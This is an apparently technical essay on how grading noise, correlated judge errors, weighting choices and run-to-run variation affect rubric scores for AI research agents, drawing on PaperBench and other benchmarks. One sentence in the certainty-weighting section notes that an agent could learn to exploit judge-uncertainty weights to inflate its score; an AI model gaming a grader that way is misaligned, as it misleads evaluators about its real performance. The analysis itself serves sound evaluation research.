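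There is less evidence for research agents, and it is mixed. The two judges in *Autorubric* agreed on 82.9% of the criteria for the weakest research assistant and 75.4% for the strongest, which suggests that good reports are harder to grade. But in *RubricAtlas*, a second judge scored research reports 8.0 points lower on average and barely changed the ranking. It reversed the order of one of the 36 pairs of agents that the first judge had scored more than one point apart. Most of the difference between those judges was therefore common to all the agents, though comparing the judges cannot reveal a bias they share.

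### How much noise reaches the total

Repeat-grading noise also passes from the criteria to the total. If the judge passes criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$ in any one grading, its verdict has a variance of $p_i(1-p_i)$. When the verdicts are independent, the repeat-grading variance of the total is

$$\text{Var}(S) = \sum_i w_i^2\, p_i(1-p_i).$$

If every verdict has the same variance $\sigma_v^2$, this simplifies to

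$$\text{Var}(S) = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective number of criteria, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of equally weighted criteria that would produce the same noise in the total score. In the rubric for the invented optimiser paper, the five criteria have weights of 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 20%. The squares of these weights add up to 0.26, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 1/0.26, or about 3.8. If the judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, each verdict has a variance of 0.09 and the total has a standard deviation of 15 points. With 100 equally weighted criteria, the standard deviation would be 3 points.

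A long rubric can have a small effective number of criteria. Suppose half the weight is split equally among four criteria in one branch and the other half among 1,000 criteria in another. Each of the four carries 12.5% of the total weight, and the effective number is about 16 rather than 1,004. Adding another thousand criteria to the larger branch would hardly change it. PaperBench's longest rubric has 1,963 criteria, of which 1,815 are Execution criteria, so its total could be much noisier than one would expect from its length, depending on the weights.

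### Errors that share a cause

Errors in grading a research submission are seldom independent across criteria. Even when a judge grades each criterion separately, as SimpleJudge does, all the verdicts depend on the same paper and files. If the judge overlooks `utils_old.py`, it may fail every criterion about the code in that file. If it misreads the paper's definition of a training schedule, the mistake can affect the verdicts on the code, the execution and the results. A single fault in the submission can also lead to errors on many criteria. When a training run stops halfway, dozens of verdicts may depend on whether a partial run counts, and an agentic judge that decides this once will apply its answer to all of them. Errors with the same cause also tend to shift the score in the same direction, so they do not cancel out in the total.

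If any two verdict errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the total becomes

$$\text{Var}(S) = \sigma_v^2\left[\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_i w_i^2\right].$$

With $n$ equal criteria, a correlation of $\rho$ between their errors multiplies the variance of the total by $1+(n-1)\rho$, as it does when an evaluator averages repeated gradings. The table gives the standard deviation of the total, in points out of 100, when each verdict has a variance of 0.09.

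| Equal criteria | Independent errors | Correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 13.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 9.5 |

With 100 criteria, a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the standard deviation, from 3 points to about 10. Increasing the number of criteria to 1,000 then barely helps, because the $\rho$ inside the brackets does not shrink. The effective number of criteria can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 10 here. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies the same formula to panels of judges. Nine models labelled the logical relation between pairs of sentences, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and a panel with that correlation, however large, could not be equivalent to more than 2.6.

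Repeating the grading can reduce error that adding more criteria does not. If an agentic judge opens different files each time, the error shared across criteria varies between gradings, and averaging four gradings cuts the standard deviation from 9.9 points to 5. Averaging does not help if the judge overlooks the same file every time.

Measurements of this correlation come from shorter texts. In Zhu's checklist study, the number of errors per answer had a variance of 0.72, compared with 0.47 if the errors had been independent. The average correlation between errors on two items was only 0.063, but the same correlation over 100 items would multiply the variance by about seven. Badly worded or difficult items explain part of the clustering, since the expected variance rose to 0.59 when Zhu allowed each item its own error rate. The rest came from errors that occurred together in the same answer.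 In Sunkavalli's essay study, the judges' leftover errors on different traits had an average correlation of 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. These values depend heavily on the statistical calibration, which shifted the range for the same human raters from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59.

Criterion scores can correlate even when the judge's errors do not. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts on five criteria, and the scores correlated so strongly that they probably reflect only two or three underlying qualities. A perfect judge would produce the same pattern if reports that are good in one respect tend to be good in others. Distinguishing correlated errors from correlated quality requires correct verdicts to compare with the judge's.

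### Why internal consistency does not measure the judge

Some evaluators use a statistic from educational testing that needs no correct verdicts. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, measures how far the items on a checklist rise and fall together. For $K$ items, where $\bar{v}_j$ is the share of submissions that pass item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the number of items passed,

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \bar{v}_j(1-\bar{v}_j)}{s^2}\right).$$

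The coefficient of internal consistency is 1 when every submission passes all the items or none of them, and close to 0 when the items are unrelated. Evaluators can compute it from a single grading, so they may mistake it for the judge's reliability.

Zhu tested whether KR-20 indicates a judge's accuracy, using answers built from known parts so that the correct verdict on every item was certain. Each answer contained a random selection of the checklist's statements, and misleading near-misses replaced many of the statements left out. The judge was wrong on 4.72% of the verdicts in the 180 answers it graded in a usable format. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have had almost the same KR-20, so a value of 0.52 was not evidence that the judge was mediocre.

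The reliability coefficient KR-20 depends mostly on how much the submissions differ. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by widening the range of answer quality. KR-20 was about the same for a judge that was wrong 20% of the time on varied answers (0.457) as for one that was wrong 10% of the time on more similar answers (0.451).

Correlated errors can even raise KR-20. If the judge had made independent errors at the same rates, KR-20 would have fallen to 0.470 on average. Its actual errors clustered within answers, which made the items look more consistent and raised KR-20 to 0.522. The same clustering makes a total score noisier, so a higher KR-20 can accompany a worse measurement. The near-perfect match with the KR-20 for the correct verdicts is therefore partly a coincidence, and with only 13 questions the difference could have been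 as large as 0.07 in either direction. Regardless of the match, KR-20 cannot separate the judge's errors from real differences between answers when there is only one judge and one prompt.

Zhu recommends publishing the coefficient next to its value for correct verdicts, along with each item's false acceptance and false rejection rates. The item rates are more useful for improving a rubric. In this study, five of the 130 items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

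### Rules that require every criterion

Suppose a grading rule requires a submission to pass every one of 20 criteria. If the submission truly meets them all and the judge passes each one independently with probability 0.98, it passes overall with probability $0.98^{20}$, or 67%. Two gradings would both pass it or both fail it with probability $0.67^2 + 0.33^2$, or 56%, although they would agree on 96% of the individual criteria.

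| Chance of passing each met criterion | 5 criteria | 20 criteria | 50 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

The example is not especially pessimistic. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that repeated verdicts on ten fixed solutions to reasoning problems agreed 98.3% of the time. Those solutions were far shorter than a research repository.

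The table also shows that a small difference in strictness can have a large effect. With 20 criteria, a judge that passes each met criterion 95% of the time passes about half as many deserving submissions as one that passes each one 98% of the time. In the re-grading by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 may therefore have passed more submissions than GPT-6 Astra even if the two judges differed only slightly on most single criteria.

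Undeserved passes are rarer, but they can still make up a large share of all passes. A submission that misses one of the 20 criteria passes 7% of the time if the judge rejects 90% of unmet criteria. If one submission in ten meets every criterion and the other nine each miss exactly one, nearly half of the passes are undeserved. If the nine each miss two, the share drops to about 9%.

Correlated errors make a weighted total noisier but make an all-must-pass result more stable. If all the false rejections in the example came from one overlooked log that affected every criterion, the submission would fail only 2% of the time instead of 33%. The share of submissions that pass therefore depends on how failures cluster as well as how many there are, whether the failures are real or the judge's mistakes. *Into the Unknown* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of its integrity criteria and GPT-5.6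 Sol passed 88.7%, yet Claude passed the integrity check on only four of its 15 submissions and GPT-5.6 Sol passed it on six. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the criteria but still failed the check on four submissions. The pass rates alone don't establish how many of these failures were the judge's mistakes.

Repeated grading helps most if the evaluator votes on each criterion before applying the rule, as Lee and colleagues did. In the example with 20 met criteria, if the errors vary between gradings, a three-of-four vote on each criterion raises the chance of a correct pass from 67% to 95%. Applying the rule to each grading first and then requiring three passes out of four lowers the chance to 59%.

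Allowing a few failed criteria also protects deserving submissions from grading errors. If the pass mark is 18 of the 20 criteria, a submission that meets all 20 passes 99% of the time. But results are now uncertain for submissions near the new threshold. One that meets 17 criteria, and so should fail, would pass about 20% of the time.

Some evaluations apply a strict rule to only part of the rubric. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a physics research benchmark, divides its criteria into blockers and non-blockers. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated laboratories, marks a few core items in each task and scores the run zero if any of them gets less than full credit. Suppose a run deserves 80 points on a task with three core items, and the judge correctly passes each item with probability 0.98. The run then scores zero about 6% of the time. This lowers its expected score to 75 and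 adds a standard deviation of 19 points, more than the noise from all five criteria in the optimiser rubric.

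## Choosing weights and the fineness of criteria

Two evaluators can agree on every verdict and still report different scores if they choose different weights. In the optimiser rubric, the method branch has weight 3, the comparison branch has weight 2, and the five verdicts give 60%. An evaluator who thinks a replication is mainly about the finding could give the method branch weight 1 and the comparison branch weight 4, and raise "wins on every dataset" from 2 to 8 within its branch. The same verdicts would then give 29%.

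Experts can reasonably disagree about what matters in a piece of research, and so about how to weight it. PaperBench's rubric writers set the weights by hand, working with an author of each paper. Each weight reflects a requirement's importance relative to its siblings in the tree, not its difficulty, so a routine step can count for more than one that takes days. Starace and colleagues accept that other versions of these rubrics would be "no less valid". A PaperBench score therefore measures replication as one author and a few engineers understood it, and neither repeated grading nor a better judge changes that.

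### Equal weights and the "pinn" rubric

Replica gives its five dimensions equal weights. In a longer rubric with equal weights, a requirement gets more weight when it is split into more criteria, so whoever splits the requirements is still choosing the weights. The optimiser submission meets three of five equally weighted criteria and again scores 60%. Suppose the rubric writer replaces "both trainings ran and saved their losses" with twelve criteria, one per dataset. The unchanged submission now meets 14 of 16 criteria and scores 87.5%. In the weighted tree, the twelve new criteria would share the old one's 10%, and the score would stay at 60%.

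The effect would be much larger in PaperBench. Its "pinn" rubric covers a paper on why physics-informed neural networks are hard to train. Of its 1,963 criteria, 1,815 concern execution, probably because the paper repeats its training runs under many settings. In the rubric for a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget after an update, nearly all criteria concern code. The table shows how much each type of criterion would count if all criteria in a rubric had equal weight.

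| Rubric | Criteria | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pinn" | 1,963 | 6.4% | 92.5% | 1.1% |
| Forgotten examples | 921 | 94.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Average of all 20 rubrics | 416 | 53% | 33% | 14% |

A submission with perfect code that never ran would score 6.4% on the first paper and 94.7% on the second. Few experts would defend that difference, because it comes from how many experiments each paper happens to list.

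Across the whole benchmark, the experts' weights may be close to equal. The agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on Code Development, almost nothing on the other types, and 21.0% overall. If Code Development carries a similar share of the weight in every paper, that share must be a little under 60%, compared with 53% under equal weights. The experts' weights therefore matter most on lopsided rubrics such as "pinn".

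The evaluator also has to decide how much each paper counts. PaperBench averages the papers' scores, so each paper counts for 5%. Pooling all 8,316 criteria instead would give one paper, "pinn", 24% of the benchmark.

### When weights reverse a ranking

If agents P and Q score $P_k$ and $Q_k$ on part $k$ of a rubric, and that part has weight $w_k$, the gap between their totals is

$$\sum_k w_k (P_k - Q_k).$$

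If P leads on every part, no choice of weights can put Q ahead. If each leads on at least one part, some weights favour P and others favour Q.

In PaperBench (2025), Starace and colleagues ran several models in BasicAgent, a simple set-up that gives the model tools and lets it end its run at any time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote more of the required code than OpenAI's o1, scoring 35.4% on Code Development to o1's 19.5%, but o1 got more of the required experiments to run, scoring 5.7% on Execution to Claude's 1.8%. The results table combines these two types of requirement under different weights.

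| Weight on code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22.0% | 14.0% |
| 40% | 15.2% | 11.2% |
| 20% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 7.1% |

o1 leads when code carries less than 3.9/(3.9 + 15.9), or 19.7%, of the weight, and Claude leads above that. In a rubric with equal weights and the same mix of code and execution criteria as "pinn", code would carry 6.5%, so o1 would lead. With the experts' weights, Claude led on "pinn" by 24.8% to 14.9%.

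A low weight on code is defensible, because code that never runs can't support a finding. But a low weight would also make the ranking depend on a few successful executions. The standard errors of the Execution scores are 0.7 and 0.9 points, and allowing for the errors in all four scores puts the crossover anywhere from about 10% to 28%. A program can also earn Execution credit by running to the end even if it computes the wrong thing.

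The ranking is far less sensitive to the weights in IterativeAgent, a set-up that stops the model from ending early and prompts it to work one step at a time. With this set-up, o1 scored 43.3% on code and 4.5% on execution, compared with 27.5% and 1.1% for Claude. Claude led only on Result Match, by 0.9% to 0%, and Result Match would need at least 79% of the weight to put Claude ahead overall.

Work that scores higher under every main heading of a rubric can still score lower on individual criteria. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three students of Korean language and literature scored six school essays and 24 model-written ones on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The model essays averaged 18.35 points more and led on content, organisation and expression, so no weighting of those three headings could reverse the result. Two formal criteria, spelling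 conventions and a suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of the gap. The school essays scored higher on creativity of content and natural phrasing, so a rubric that gave most of its weight to these two criteria would rank them first.

Park and Han's rubric gives expression 50 of 100 points, whereas the national framework behind it gives expression 10 of 45. The models still led under the alternative weightings that Park and Han tried. Such a check requires no new grading, because the evaluator can recompute the totals from the stored verdicts.

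### Leaving out everything but the code

PaperBench Code-Dev, the code-only version, gives Execution and Result Match a weight of zero. It skips the reproduction step, so neither the agents nor the evaluators need a GPU, and grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66.

For o1, the correlation between scores on the full and code-only versions is only 0.48. Starace and colleagues also fitted a line that predicts the full score as 0.45 times the code-only score plus 5 points. With IterativeAgent, o1 averaged 43.4% on Code-Dev, which gives a predicted full score of 24.5%, and its actual full score was 24.4%. A fitted line is expected to match the average well, but a correlation of 0.48 means that the code-only scores explain only 23% of the variation in the full scores. A good code score on a particular paper is therefore weak evidence that the replication would have worked. Some of the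 mismatch must come from differences between runs.

The figure covers one model, so it does not show how well Code-Dev ranks different agents. The full benchmark provides indirect evidence, since ranking the six BasicAgent models by Code Development score gives the same order as ranking them by total score, except that o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash swap the last two places. This agreement is unsurprising because agents earned most of their points from code in 2025. Agents that routinely get their experiments to run would differ more on the criteria that Code-Dev leaves out.

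### Weights set by a model

Asking an expert to weight hundreds of criteria is expensive, so several groups have tried using a language model instead. Three experiments from October 2026 compared ways of combining verdicts. They used pairs of shorter answers rather than research submissions. People had already chosen the better answer in each pair, and the experiments measured how often that answer received the higher rubric score.

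Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, varied the aggregation while holding the criteria and verdicts fixed. Their baseline weighted each criterion in proportion to a model's 1-to-5 rating of its importance. They compared this with passing scores up a tree and with WU, which gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together. Neither alternative helped consistently with either of the two judges.

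In *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a model instead compares the criteria two at a time. It sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. If criterion $i$ is more important than criterion $j$, the entry $a_{ij}$ in a table of comparisons is a fixed number $\alpha$ above 1, and $a_{ji}$ is $1/\alpha$. Ties get 1. The weights $w$ are the solution of

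$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w,$$

where $A$ is the table and $\lambda_{\max}$ its largest eigenvalue. For example, suppose the model puts the update rule above the learning-rate schedule and both of them above the saved losses. With $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 49%, 31% and 20%. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, for instance by going round in a circle, the model repeats them with its earlier reasons in view.

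The table shows each scheme's accuracy. The last column is for RubricBench, a set of answer pairs with expert-written criteria, which Qian and colleagues also used.

| Weighting scheme | Qian, DeepSeek judge | Qian, Llama judge | Yang, Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | – | – | 77.1% |
| Model rates or weights each criterion | 73.2% | 73.0% | 77.8% |
| Same ratings, combined through a tree | 72.6% | 71.3% | – |
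| WU | 72.2% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| Model compares criteria in pairs | – | – | 79.5% |

The two papers' results agree where their comparisons overlap, with WU doing about as well as weights that a model assigns directly. Qian and colleagues conclude that aggregation offers limited gains, while Yang and colleagues report consistent ones. But Qian and colleagues' baseline already weights criteria by importance, so their results don't measure the effect of moving away from equal weights. They also did not test pairwise comparison, which accounts for most of the gain in the last column.

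Their conclusion may still be too general. On the other five benchmarks that Yang and colleagues used, WU beat directly assigned weights by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. Directly assigned weights were unreliable, beating equal weights on four of the six benchmarks and losing on two. Pairwise comparison beat equal weights on all six, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the threshold for contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may slightly overstate their method's advantage, although any $\alpha$ of 2 or more gave similar results.

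Pairwise comparison would be hard to apply to a long research rubric. With $K$ criteria, one round takes $K(K-1)$ questions, which is 4,692 for PaperBench's shortest rubric and almost 3.9 million for "pinn". Comparing only siblings in the tree would take far fewer questions, such as 20 for a branch with five children. Yang and colleagues also warn that the model may lack the knowledge to judge what matters in a specialised field.

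The gains may be smaller on research rubrics too. With a few equally weighted criteria, two answers often tie, and a tie earned half credit in this test. Unequal weights break many of those ties, and sensible weights break them correctly more than half the time. Totals based on hundreds of criteria seldom tie, so weights have few ties to break. These tests also measure only which answer scores higher, so they can't show whether a score of 40% fairly describes a submission.

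### Weighting by certainty

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, base the weights on how sure the judge is. The judge answers each criterion six times at temperature 0, under six wordings of the instructions. The majority answer becomes the verdict, and $s$ is the distance between that verdict and the share of answers that said "met". If five of six said "met", $s$ is 1/6. The method then looks up about 2,000 earlier verdicts on criteria with a reference label, and finds the distance $s_i$ between the share of "met" answers and the label in each case. The weight before rescaling is

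$$\frac{1 + \text{number of cases with } s_i \ge s}{N + 1},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled cases. A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. If only 15% of the labelled cases were off by 1/6 or more, the five-to-one verdict gets about 0.15.

This method beat equal weights on all five benchmarks with all three judges. On ResearchQA, whose questions and criteria come from survey articles, accuracy rose from 61–63% to 68–70%. Part of that gain comes from the six wordings changing some verdicts, but the weights help even when the verdicts stay the same. With Qwen 3.8 Max as the judge on ResearchQA, equal weights gave 60.9% accuracy with single verdicts and 63.3% with majority verdicts, while certainty weights gave 66.6% and 69.2%.

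These results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, because both weighting schemes beat equal weights and Pan and colleagues did not compare theirs with importance weights. Importance weights reflect what the evaluator wants to measure, while certainty weights depend on what the judge can measure reliably. An evaluator could multiply the two, although neither paper tested this.

Giving less weight to uncertain verdicts may be sensible when choosing between two chatbot answers, but in a research score it changes what the score means. PaperBench's judge agreed with experts least on Code Development and most on Result Match, so weighting by certainty would probably shift weight from the code to the results, whatever the paper's author thought important. In Park and Han's study, the readers agreed poorly on creativity and natural phrasing, the criteria that favoured the students,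 so discounting those criteria would have widened the models' lead.

The weights also depend on the submission. Suppose two submissions each meet six of ten equally important criteria. The judge is sure about all ten verdicts on the first, which scores 60%. On the second, it is unsure about two of the four failures, so each of those gets a weight of 0.15 instead of 1. The second submission scores 6/8.3, or 72%, because two of its failures are harder to recognise. An agent could learn to exploit this. It is safer to keep the expert's weight on an important criterion and check the doubtful verdict with extra gradings or a human review.

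### How small a criterion should be

Starace and colleagues favor small criteria because partial attempts can earn credit and a narrow question is easier for the judge. One criterion, from the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper, requires the program to rescale a reward to lie between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down, which a grader can check against the code. With a criterion such as "the method is implemented", the grader would have to decide how many such details could be wrong before the whole method failed.

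Small criteria take a lot of work to write and grade. Starace and colleagues expect evaluators to be able to use coarser rubrics as judges become more reliable.

PaperBench tested coarser criteria by pruning its rubric tree. Everything below a chosen depth was merged into one long requirement, which the judge scored between 0 and 1 instead of giving a verdict on each part. On one JudgeEval submission, for a paper with 361 criteria, cutting the tree at depth three made grading ten times cheaper and left the total close to its unpruned value. PaperBench describes the result as preliminary and reports unsatisfactory performance in other cases. A single matching total is weak evidence, because errors on the merged parts can cancel. Pruning also leaves the judge to balance the merged parts, so the experts' weights no longer determine the score below the cut.

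A judge could also save work by checking the broad headings first and opening only the branches that look faulty. Qian and colleagues tested this by editing correct answers to break known criteria, then counting how often a judge identified exactly the broken ones. When the faults lay in several branches, DeepSeek's model succeeded on 23.9% of answers if it judged each criterion alone, but on only 16.4% if it first chose which branches to inspect. If it missed a fault at a heading, it never checked the criteria below. It did best, at 28.2%, when it judged every criterion and was shown the headings above each one. The methods ranked in the same order with Llama 3.1 405B, but the differences were smaller. PaperBench already shows its judge the headings above each criterion.

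The strongest evidence against splitting criteria comes from a RAND paper, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic graded work that experts had already scored. In the simplest method, the model read the whole rubric and gave one score. For student essays and chatbots' answers to harmful requests, the alternative was to grade against six or nine smaller criteria that another model had derived from the rubric. For two biology tests, the alternative was to grade the experts' items one at a time. The errors are average distances from the expert score, as a fraction of the scale, and the ranges cover the five models.

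| Test | Whole rubric | Split criteria | Models that did worse with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.12–0.14 | 0.14–0.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.10–0.15 | 0.20–0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| Biology answers | 0.12–0.26 | 0.14–0.16 | 2 of 5 |
| Agents ordering DNA sequences | 0.04–0.11 | 0.08–0.13 | 5 of 5 |

On the biology answers, item-by-item grading helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones, perhaps because small models struggle with many requirements at once. The two methods' 95% intervals overlap for every model on both biology tests.

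The first two rows are weaker evidence against PaperBench's design than they look. The essay experts gave a single overall mark from 1 to 6, so the split version had to reproduce an overall impression as a weighted sum. Dev and colleagues tuned the weights on synthetic examples and suspect the tuning did not carry over to real work. Poor weights could explain the larger errors even if every verdict was right. In PaperBench, the weighted sum defines the score, and experts wrote the criteria. PaperBench's judge was also a reasoning model, whereas none of the RAND judges was.

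The DNA-ordering test is the closest to a research evaluation because the judge reads the long log of an agent's work. Splitting the criteria did slightly worse on this test, and tuned weights can't explain the result because there were none. The steps of such a task depend on one another, so a judge that sees one item at a time may credit a late step even though earlier steps failed. SimpleJudge has the same weakness. Grading JudgeEval's submissions with both split and merged criteria, and comparing each set of scores with the human labels, would show whether this weakness outweighs the benefit of narrow questions.

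## Combining grading noise with variation in the agent's work

Scores from repeated runs of an agent vary because of both differences in its work and noise in the judge's grading. Averaging in a second grading of the same run reduces only the judge's noise, while averaging in a second run reduces both sources of variation, so evaluators need to know the size of each to spend their money well.

### Runs within a task, gradings within a run

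Suppose an agent attempts one task $R$ times and a judge grades each submission $J$ times. Statisticians call this design nested, because each grading belongs to a single run. Grading $j$ of run $r$ gives the score

$$x_{rj} = \mu + u_r + e_{rj},$$

where $\mu$ is the agent's long-run average on the task under this judge, $u_r$ is how far the work in run $r$ lies above or below that average, and $e_{rj}$ is the error of the single grading. If the $u_r$ have variance $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$, the $e_{rj}$ have the repeat-grading variance $\sigma_g^2$, and all of them are independent, the average of the $RJ$ scores has variance

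$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{RJ}.$$

More runs shrink both terms. More gradings of the same runs shrink only the second, so the variance can never fall below $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R$.

Judge bias, including any agent-by-judge interaction, is part of $\mu$, so it is outside this formula and more runs do not reduce it.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this fixed part can be on a chat benchmark. Five models answered each of MT-Bench's 80 questions ten times, and the same five models judged every answer on a scale from 1 to 10. For GPT-5.2, the variance between repeated answers to a question was 0.08, and the variance between the judges' average scores was 0.34. Averaging over 80 questions divides the first variance by 80 but does not reduce the second. With one answer per question and one randomly chosen judge,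 the choice of judge caused more than 94% of the variance in each model's benchmark score.

### Separating the two parts

If a judge grades each run only once, the scores have a variance of $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_g^2$, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two terms. Scores of 20, 30 and 40 could come from an inconsistent agent and a consistent judge, or the reverse.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) documents this problem in LiveMCPBench, a test of tool-using agents. Over 23 complete runs of one configuration on the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Each run also used a new list of key points for the judge and was graded separately, so the variation could have come from the agent, the evaluator or both. If outcomes on the 95 tasks were independent, the standard deviation at the average score of 69.4% would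 be at most 4.7 points. The larger observed spread may mean that something affected many tasks at once, but with 23 runs it could be chance.

Regrading makes the separation possible. Differences between gradings of the same run come only from the judge, so with $\bar{x}_r$ as the average for run $r$, the estimate of the grading variance is

$$\hat{\sigma}_g^2 = \frac{1}{R(J-1)} \sum_{r}\sum_{j} (x_{rj} - \bar{x}_r)^2.$$

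The variance of the run averages,

$$s_m^2 = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_r (\bar{x}_r - \bar{x})^2,$$

contains the run variance plus the grading noise that remains after averaging $J$ gradings. Subtracting that remainder gives

$$\hat{\sigma}_{\text{run}}^2 = s_m^2 - \frac{\hat{\sigma}_g^2}{J}.$$

Here is an invented example with four runs of one task and two gradings of each.

| Run | First grading | Second grading | Average |
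|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 26 | 24 |
| 2 | 34 | 32 | 33 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | 18 |
| 4 | 31 | 27 | 29 |

With two gradings, each run contributes half the squared difference between its two scores, for a total of 8 + 2 + 18 + 8 = 36. The grading variance is 36/4 = 9. The run averages differ from the overall average of 26 by −2, 7, −8 and 3, so $s_m^2$ is 126/3 = 42, and the run variance is 42 − 9/2 = 37.5. The standard deviations are 3 points for the judge and 6.1 for the agent.

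The standard error of the overall average is $\sqrt{42/4}$, or 3.2 points. Treating the eight scores as independent would give 2.3 points, which is too small because two gradings of one run provide little information about the next run. The split between grading noise and run-to-run variation isn't needed for this calculation, but it is useful for planning. Unlimited gradings of these four runs would lower the standard error only to 3.1 points, whereas four more runs, each graded twice, would lower it to about 2.3.

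With few repeats, subtracting the grading variance from the rerun variance can give a negative estimate of the agent's own variance. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, reports three complete reruns of Kimi 2.6 and, separately, three gradings of fixed recordings of its work. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.70 points over the reruns and 0.79 over the gradings. If the rerun figure includes the judge's noise, the estimate of the agent's variance is negative. This is unsurprising, because a standard deviation based on three values is uncertain by about half. Evaluators usually set a negative estimate to zero, but pooling the estimates over many tasks is a better remedy.

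An evaluator can regrade a sample of the submissions instead of all of them, but the sample should be random. Regrading only submissions with surprising scores would exaggerate the noise, since judge errors caused some of the surprises. Regrading many empty submissions would understate the noise, since they score zero every time.

### PaperBench's three runs per paper

Starace and colleagues ran each agent three times on each paper in their main experiment and warned that scores on the same paper varied widely. For example, on "lbcs", a paper about finding the smallest training subset that preserves a model's performance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the BasicAgent set-up scored 0.128, 0.103 and 0.364. The average is 0.198 and the standard deviation is 0.144, which includes both variation in the agent's work and noise in the judge's grading.

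The results table gives a standard error of 0.068 for these scores. This is the result of dividing the sum of squared deviations, 0.0415, by the number of runs, $n = 3$, taking the square root and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$. Dividing by $n$ understates the spread of so few scores, as it does for repeated gradings. Dividing by $n-1$ instead gives a standard error of 0.083. The other standard errors in the table were also calculated with $n$ and are also about 18% too small.

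Even a standard error of 0.083 makes the result look more certain than three runs allow. With only three values, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to either side instead of the usual two, so it covers every score from 0 to 0.56. The scores for a single paper are therefore very weak evidence of how well an agent replicates it.

An estimate that pools the squared deviations over all 20 papers is much steadier. The pooled standard deviation between runs on the same paper was 6.6 points for Claude and 7.3 for o1. The spread differed a lot between papers. Claude scored between 27.3% and 31.5% on a paper about robust image models, while o1 scored 44.8%, 22.9% and 9.8% on one about adapting image models with learned masks.

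Without regrading, we can't tell how much of the 6.6-point standard deviation comes from the judge. A grading standard deviation of 2 points would account for 9% of the variance, and one of 4 points for 37%. The higher figure is possible, since regrading long reports in *RubricAtlas* gave a standard deviation of about 4.1 points per report. But even with that much noise, two gradings of the same report would typically differ by about 6 points, far less than the 26 between Claude's worst and best runs on "lbcs". Most of that gap probably came from the agent, unless the judge missed a central file and many verdicts changed together.

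Regrading 20 of Claude's 60 submissions once would be enough to estimate the judge's standard deviation to within about 16%. This would cost $1,320, at $66 per submission. Producing the 60 runs would cost $24,000, at the $400 per run that Starace and colleagues give for o1 in the IterativeAgent set-up.

Agents' work also varies a great deal when no judge is involved. Ye and colleagues grade their astrophysics replications with a program, so identical answers always get the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22% over its attempts but reached 39% when only the best attempts counted. With a model judge, a best-of-several score would also favor submissions that the judge happened to score too high. An evaluator can remove that bias by regrading the selected submission and using only the new score.

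Into the Unknown has the opposite gap to PaperBench. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the judge graded each submission four times (Alfaqeeh et al.). This design can estimate grading noise but not run-to-run variance, so it can't show whether the agents would rank in the same order in a second set of runs.

### What the benchmark's error bars cover

Starace and colleagues report that Claude scores 21.0% on the whole benchmark, with a standard error of 0.8 points calculated across seeds, each of which is one pass through all the papers. In the run table, Claude's three passes average 18.2%, 21.7% and 19.6%. The mean of these is 19.8%, slightly below the reported figure, and its standard error is 0.8 points if the variance is calculated with a divisor of $n$, or 1.0 with $n-1$. The run table also gives standard errors of 0.8 and 1.0 for o1, but the paper reports only 0.3.

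Each pass consists of new runs and new gradings, so this error bar includes both kinds of noise. It does not include the judge's bias or the effects of the choice of judge, rubric and papers, which were the same in every pass. Claude's average score per paper ranged from 5% to 41%, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. If the 20 papers are treated as a sample of machine-learning papers in general, the standard error is $8.9/\sqrt{20}$, or 2.0 points. This figure already includes the run and grading noise, which affects each paper's average.

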